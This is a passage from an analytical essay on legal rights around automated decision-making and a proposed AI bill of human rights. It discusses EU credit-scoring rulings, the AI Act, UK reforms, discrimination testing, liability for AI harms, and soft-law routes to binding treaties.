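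The Court of Justice of the EU closed much of this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It also read the article as a ban that applies whether or not the person invokes it. The agency in the example would therefore need to rely on one of the three exceptions. But the ruling helps the man only if the bank relied heavily on the score, which he may struggle to prove.

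He may also want to know why his score was low. In February 2025 the same court ruled on a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, whose automated credit check had led a mobile phone company to refuse a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The court held that people in this position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their data into the result. A complicated formula is not enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the outcome may be. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer can see. The man might then learn that an unpaid bill lowered his score, and be able to show that the bill was not his.

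Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives him a separate right to an explanation from the bank. It covers decisions based on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The bank must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 applies even if an employee took a real part in the decision. It does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

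The start date of this protection is less clear. The Council of the EU (2026), which represents member states' governments, approved amendments to the AI Act last summer. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* describes a compromise text under which certain obligations for this group of high-risk systems start only on 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main high-risk obligations but depends on the same classification, so lenders could dispute whether it applies before then.

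If the man gets his explanation and asks for a human to reconsider, the GDPR gives little guidance on what the reviewer must do. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) repeats an earlier description of the right to contest as "barely articulated", and argues that explanations alone do not satisfy it. An employee who sees only the same score has little basis for overruling it. EU law has so far done more to help the man understand the refusal than to guarantee him a fresh human judgment.

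### Recent changes in the EU and the UK

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban on automated decisions and make such decisions easier.

Member states seem to have resisted the change to Article 22. A draft compromise between their governments appeared to drop it, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. In June a joint draft from two European Parliament committees largely kept the GDPR's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, the date of the Council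 of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The next day White wrote in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks could begin once Parliament had settled its own position. Article 22 was still unchanged at that point.

The UK has gone further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets organisations make solely automated decisions by default, including most predictions about consumer credit, as *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains. They must tell people about the decisions, let them comment, and provide human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter rules remain for sensitive data. A decision counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", and a government minister can help define what that means. Critics fear that this will encourage token human checks.

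The British change shows a weakness in counting legal texts. A survey could list the UK as recognising the right both before and after the Act, because people can still ask for a human. But a borrower who never complains has lost the protection of the general ban.

### Would existing law be enough?

Elena Abrusci of Brunel University London and Richard Mackenzie-Gray Scott of Oxford doubt that a new human right is necessary. In *AI: we may not need a new human right* (2023), they accept that automated decisions can cause harm, such as by reinforcing racial bias, but argue that laws to deal with it already exist. Mackenzie-Gray Scott belongs to Oxford's Bonavero Institute of Human Rights, which is separate from the Institute for Ethics in AI but helped organise one of Shany's consultations. In *Data and Democracy* (2026), a paper for the campaign body Open Rights Group, he calls for an AI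 regulator that is independent of government and industry, with proper funding and enforcement powers.

Shany replies that existing human rights cover only part of the problem. Due process may require a human in legal proceedings, and the ban on degrading treatment may help in humiliating cases, but neither clearly covers a refused loan. Judges could interpret existing rights more broadly. Shany examines the limits of this approach in *How far can you go?* (2025), and according to the white paper, it can provoke a political backlash and produce "mega-rights", such as privacy, that are hard to define or apply. Shany would rather have representative bodies write new rights than leave this to judges and experts. Some of the experts he consulted disagreed and preferred to build gradually on existing law.

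The credit cases partly support both sides. The court could treat a score as a decision because the GDPR contains a specific rule on automated decisions. A general right to privacy would have been a much less certain basis, which favours Shany's position. But that rule had applied for more than five years when the court decided the SCHUFA case, and its predecessor for far longer. A regulator that inspected credit agencies could have helped borrowers who never went to court, whether or not anyone called the rule a human right.

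### Better machines instead of human decisions

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, questions whether the right has a good justification. He concentrates on decisions that governments make in large numbers and have plenty of past data on, such as those about welfare, hiring and bail. He points out that humans are involved in machine decisions too, because they design the systems, so he thinks the real dispute is about when humans take part.

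Huq considers whether a general right to a human decision could rest on accuracy, on people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, on the need for reasoned and individual treatment, or on wider harms to society. He concludes that none is sufficient and instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court.

One of his examples shows that preferring human judgment can lead to worse results. Flint, Michigan, had a machine learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to human judgment in 2018 and found far fewer.

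Another of his examples supports the opposite conclusion. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake came to light only when a conscientious official looked into it. Calibration in the usual statistical sense would not have prevented this. For example, a credit score is well calibrated if about 10% of the borrowers given a 10% risk of default do default. A score can be well calibrated across a group and still be seriously wrong about individuals. The man refused a loan could reasonably want both a well-tested score and a person who can correct his file.

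Shany does not answer Huq with the 2023 argument, which shows that lawmakers have offered justifications but not that those justifications succeed. To answer Huq, Shany has to rely on the claim that submitting to a machine's authority is an affront to dignity even when the machine is accurate. Statutes cannot establish that claim because it is philosophical.

### Humans before, after and above the loop

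Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a professor in Oxford's law faculty, is more severe about the right's record. In the abstract of *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), he concludes that the right "has failed on all counts", from making decisions accurate to protecting dignity. The usual remedy is a "human in the loop", who takes part in each decision. Adams-Prassl wants the law to involve people "before, after, and above the loop", either in addition or instead, and to give them other ways to shape and contest automated decisions.

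For the credit agency, this could mean that people affected by the scores have a say before lenders start using them, that borrowers can challenge refusals, and that a regulator supervises the whole system. Shany's proposal already includes the appeal and some oversight, so the two are closer than Adams-Prassl's verdict suggests. They differ more on where to begin, because Shany starts with an individual who can refuse or challenge a decision, whereas public involvement and supervision would not depend on anyone complaining.

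To judge whether Article 22 has failed as completely as Adams-Prassl believes, researchers would need to know how many people ask for a human review, how often the reviewer changes the result, and whether those changes are improvements.

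## Discrimination, accountability and the proposed AI bill of human rights

The right to a human decision is one of seven rights that Shany proposed in his November 2025 white paper. Two of the others, on discrimination and accountability, address problems that a human reviewer may be unable to fix. An official who rechecks one refused claim will not see that the software rejects claims from one neighbourhood more often than from another, and cannot make the developer pay for the harm.

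### What the experts agreed on

Shany's partners for the four consultations were Oxford's Bonavero Institute of Human Rights, Harvard's Human Rights Program, the Centre for Human Rights in Pretoria, and the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights. He does not say how many people took part or how the organisers chose them, so readers cannot tell how many people he means when he writes that "many" or "most" participants held a view.

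Participants broadly agreed that more detailed human rights standards for AI would be useful. Most accepted in principle that new norms could complement existing rights, though some doubted that states would adopt any at present. Participants also largely agreed that a global treaty was unlikely, and that any that states did conclude would be heavily diluted. They were only slightly more hopeful about adding an AI protocol to a regional human rights treaty. Many thought a soft-law text was the most realistic first step.

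They disagreed about whether the world needs a new bill of rights. Some preferred to let judges and academics develop existing rights through rulings and detailed case studies, or to write standards sector by sector. Shany attributes the split partly to different views on whether judges and other experts should make human rights law, and partly to different views of what is politically possible.

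Shany himself concluded that new protections are urgent and chose the seven rights. He drew on academic literature, existing law and recent AI legislation as well as the consultations, and he does not report that participants endorsed each right. *AI Bill of Human rights*, a web page about the project from the Institute for Ethics in AI, says the research "made clear that the world could greatly benefit" from such a bill, which is a stronger claim than the white paper's account of the consultations supports.

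### Too vague or too technical

Shany thinks existing AI instruments give people less than a human rights treaty would. Some are too general to guide governments, some are so technical that it is unclear which right they protect, and several do not use the language of human rights. His main examples are the Council of Europe's convention on AI and the EU's AI Act.

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU, that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 9 covers accountability in a single sentence, which requires each state to "adopt or maintain measures to ensure accountability and responsibility" for the harm AI does to human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). It gives no guidance on whether governments should make developers carry insurance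 or make hospitals keep records of how they use AI.

Shany takes his examples from the chapter of general principles, which makes the convention look vaguer than it is. According to a summary by the Council of Europe, states must also ensure that people affected by an AI system can get enough information to challenge its decisions and can complain to an authority. Those duties would benefit the woman who was refused help with her rent. But each state decides how to carry them out, and can either apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen the first option and Ukraine the second, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in a Dutch treaty database.

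The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to eucrim's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. Overheid.nl lists 20 states and the EU as signatories, but only the EU, which is not a member state, has ratified the convention, in May 2026. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) shows no further ratification in November.

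The AI Act is already EU law and is far more detailed. Its ban on manipulative AI, for example, applies only if a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The system must also seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A company's lawyer can use these conditions as a checklist, but the ban does not name the human right it protects. Shany compares the Act to consumer protection law because it mainly governs relations between companies and the people who use or encounter their products. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, an area where governments can do people great harm. The convention has similar gaps for defence and national security.

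The convention and the AI Act can work together. When the EU ratified the convention, it declared that it would use the Act to apply the convention to private companies. Inside the EU, the convention's general duty and the Act's technical rules will therefore overlap considerably, and the case for a third text between them is weaker than Shany's contrast suggests. People outside the EU gain much less from this arrangement.

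### The seven rights

Shany proposes:

1. A right of access to AI systems that are safe, reliable and reasonably available.
2. Protection of privacy against harmful uses of AI, such as mass surveillance.
3. Freedom from algorithmic bias and unfairness.
4. A right to know when AI is in use and to receive an understandable explanation of its decisions.
5. Protection from manipulation by AI, including systems that exploit people's weaknesses.
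6. A right to a human decision, and to deal with a human in sensitive matters.
7. A right to accountability for harm that AI causes.

He gives each right a rationale, a scope and a set of limits but does not draft the articles, so a government could not adopt the list as it stands.

Several of the rights largely apply older ones. The treaties already protect privacy and equality, and the right to accountability is a version of the right to an effective remedy. Access to AI draws partly on an existing right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, which Shany calls "somewhat esoteric". Protection from manipulation goes further than existing law. Freedom of thought already rules out complete control of a person's mind, but Shany also wants to cover weaker influences, such as a chatbot that poses as a human to win someone's trust.

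Many human rights advocates are wary of lists like this because of rights inflation, the worry that adding new human rights weakens the existing ones. Shany replies that human rights law has always grown by filling gaps, and that most of his proposals build on rights people already have. This answers only part of the worry. If the right against algorithmic bias mainly spells out what equality requires, the UN Human Rights Committee could put the same detail in a general comment explaining existing treaty rights, without lengthening the list. Shany does not rely on general comments because he wants representative bodies to shape the law. The right of access looks most exposed to the objection. It depends on budgets and allows gradual progress, so a government could fall far short of it for years without clearly violating it.

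Proposing new rights can also weaken claims under existing law, even before anyone adopts the new rights. Suppose a rejected job applicant sues over biased software under existing equality law. The employer could argue that nobody would be asking for a new right if the old one covered her case. Shany sensibly says his list would add to existing law, not replace it, but a company's lawyers could still quote his view that it is "highly debatable" whether existing rights to information and protections against arbitrariness cover all private uses of AI.

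### Proxies and protected groups

Suppose an employer's software learns from past hires and gives lower scores to applicants with career gaps. It has no record of anyone's sex, but if female applicants have more gaps because they took time off to raise children, the gaps are a proxy for sex. Lawyers call this indirect discrimination, and existing law can often deal with it once somebody finds it.

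The software might also mark down people who apply late at night from an old phone, though they do not belong to a group that equality law has traditionally protected. Shany argues that AI relies on so many proxies that the law must reach beyond the historically protected categories. He also wants the law to cover systems that entrench economic divisions across a whole society. Courts already have some room to protect new groups, because the list of protected grounds in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights ends with "other status". But an employer cannot easily predict which new groups a court would recognise.

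Software can also discriminate against people with a particular combination of traits. It might shortlist women and older people at normal rates overall but reject nearly all older women. Checking sex and age separately would miss this. The equality committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly (PACE) has warned that AI can make discrimination "less visible and more difficult to challenge".

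Shany therefore wants disparity testing, in which developers or independent testers compare a system's results for different groups, before launch and while it is in use. He thinks these statistics matter more as evidence when nobody can see how a system reaches its decisions. The rent claimant would not have to understand the agency's software if the agency had to show how often it rejected people from each group. But testers need to know who belongs to which group, so they would have to collect sensitive data, which the right to privacy would normally discourage.

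A test may also reveal a disparity without settling whether it is unfair. For example, a lender's software might sort borrowers into two classes, with a 10% and a 50% risk of default, and the lender might refuse everyone in the riskier class. Suppose that class includes 20 of the 100 borrowers in group A and 60 of the 100 in group B. If the risk figures are accurate for both groups, the lender turns away 10 of the 82 people in group A who would have repaid, or 12%, and 30 of the 66 in group B, or 45%. The score is statistically well calibrated, but the lender refuses reliable borrowers in group B almost four times as often as those in group A.

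Shany explains that human rights law allows a distinction if the criteria are objective and reasonable and the harm is proportionate to the benefit to society. The risk of default is clearly relevant to a loan, so the lender's case would probably depend on proportionality. If the lender could identify many of group B's reliable borrowers by also checking rent payments, at little extra cost, its present method would be hard to defend. If the only way to remove the disparity was to ignore risk altogether, the disparity might be lawful. Shany accepts that profiling is sometimes legitimate and that measures to correct a bias can raise fairness problems of their own. He does not say how large a disparity has to be before a developer must act.

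He adds that some institutions guard against prejudice by having a diverse panel make decisions. If one AI system replaces the panel, that safeguard disappears even if nobody repeals the rule that created it.

The Institute is also linked to work on algorithmic discrimination through Joy Buolamwini, a fellow of its Accelerator Fellowship Programme who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and wrote *Unmasking AI*. She took part in Shany's July 2025 discussion in London and closed it with a poem about people harmed by algorithms, as Rivers reported.

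### Who answers for the harm

Suppose a public hospital uses AI to read chest scans. The developer trained the system on images from older scanners, and the vendor did not pass on a warning about newer ones. The hospital bought a new scanner without rechecking the results, and a tired doctor accepted a report that missed a patient's tumour. All four contributed, but perhaps none did enough wrong for a court to hold them responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum discussed this problem of "many hands" in connection with computers in 1996. AI adds to the problem because the developer may have been unable to foresee the mistake and nobody intended it.

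To provide an effective remedy under the Covenant, a state must have a court or other body decide the claim and must enforce the result. The remedy must be available even if the person responsible was acting as an official. Shany notes that AI often creates the opposite difficulty, because a company may escape responsibility on the ground that it is not part of the state.

The right he proposes would require everyone involved in designing, selling, using and overseeing a system to assess and reduce the risks to people's rights and to test the system before launch. Afterwards they would have to monitor it, handle complaints and respond to new information about its dangers. The separate right to transparency would require developers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) to tell the relevant public about incidents and weaknesses. In the example, the developer might have to test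 the system on newer scanners or warn hospitals not to use it with them, and the hospital might have to check its results after changing equipment. Most of these duties would apply even if nobody complained, which would help patients who never learn that AI had any part in a missed diagnosis.

After the harm has happened, the patient still needs someone to sue. Shany suggests two changes to liability law for some cases. One is strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was not at fault. The other is to reverse the burden of proof, so that the company would have to show, for instance, that its system did not cause the harm. Either change would help a patient who cannot inspect the software. He also wants states to cooperate, since the developer, the seller and the patient may be in three different countries.

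The limits he accepts would partly undo this. "Safe harbours" would protect companies from liability if they followed the industry's best standards, as long as a general compensation fund or something similar made up for it. He would also make compensation proportionate to how predictable the harm was and how hard the company had tried to prevent it. A careful developer might therefore owe little for an unforeseeable error, although such errors are one of his main reasons for proposing the right. The patient would depend on the fund, and Shany does not say who would pay into it.

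### From soft law to binding law

Shany recommends starting with a soft-law text that lists the rights and explains how they apply. Deciding which institutions would apply them could wait. An international organisation, professional association, civil society group or university could adopt the text. States could later turn it into binding law.

One of his models is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Work on it began during the Second World War, when agreement between states looked very unlikely. In 1940, a group chaired by Lord Sankey prepared a declaration from a draft by the novelist H. G. Wells. The American Law Institute, a professional body, published its own draft in 1946. The UN negotiated the Declaration between 1946 and 1948. It did not bind states, but it became the basis for two binding covenants in 1966.

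The other model is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. John Ruggie, a special representative of the UN Secretary-General, published a framework in 2008 that developed into the Guiding Principles in 2011. These influenced national and regional laws, including the EU's 2024 directive on corporate due diligence. Shany calls efforts so far to agree a binding treaty on the subject "futile".

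Both models show that soft law can lead to binding law, but slowly. The covenants came 18 years after the Universal Declaration. Shany argues for acting now because safeguards may later be "too expensive or impossible to retrofit", and AI systems will change a great deal in 18 years. A third model he mentions, the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, is also a warning, because the US government has since abandoned it. He admires its format, which sets out five rights in an average of 234 words each and then gives reasons, practical expectations and examples. The blueprint's architect, Alondra Nelson, is also a fellow of the programme.

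The proposal also faces a tension between speed and legitimacy. Shany wants democratic bodies to decide what the rights contain, but universities and professional associations can act fastest because they do not need a parliament's agreement. He presents his list as an invitation to a wider debate, which is reasonable for a first draft. But if courts began relying on a text that only experts had approved, his objection to expert-made law would apply to his own bill.

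Companies are also free to ignore soft law. Shany admits that his approach largely avoids the question of binding duties for companies, though he thinks the law should eventually impose them. In the meantime, he thinks the bill could reduce legal uncertainty for companies. That seems doubtful, because a company cannot learn from a non-binding text what a court will require.

Globethics' *Promoting and advancing human rights in global AI ecosystems* (2026) argues instead for a binding treaty, the proposed "Munich Convention on AI, Data, and Human Rights". More than 50 experts contributed to the proposal. A treaty would give victims a firmer basis for their claims if enough states joined and carried it out. But no state has ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention, more than two years after it opened for signature.

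### Reception since publication

Shany presented the white paper on a lecture tour in Asia in January 2026, including a talk at Korea University (Institute for Ethics in AI, *Professor Yuval Shany extends global dialogue on an International AI bill*, 2026). The Institute scheduled the official launch for 18 February at Lady Margaret Hall in Oxford (event page, *Shaping the future of AI and human rights*). These events publicised the proposal but were not steps towards adopting it.

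The UN Human Rights Council's resolution of October 2026 is a more important official development. It calls for due diligence and impact assessments, which overlap with the duties in the right to accountability that Shany proposes. The resolution is also soft law, so the hospital in the example would have to change its practice only if its own government turned these calls into rules.
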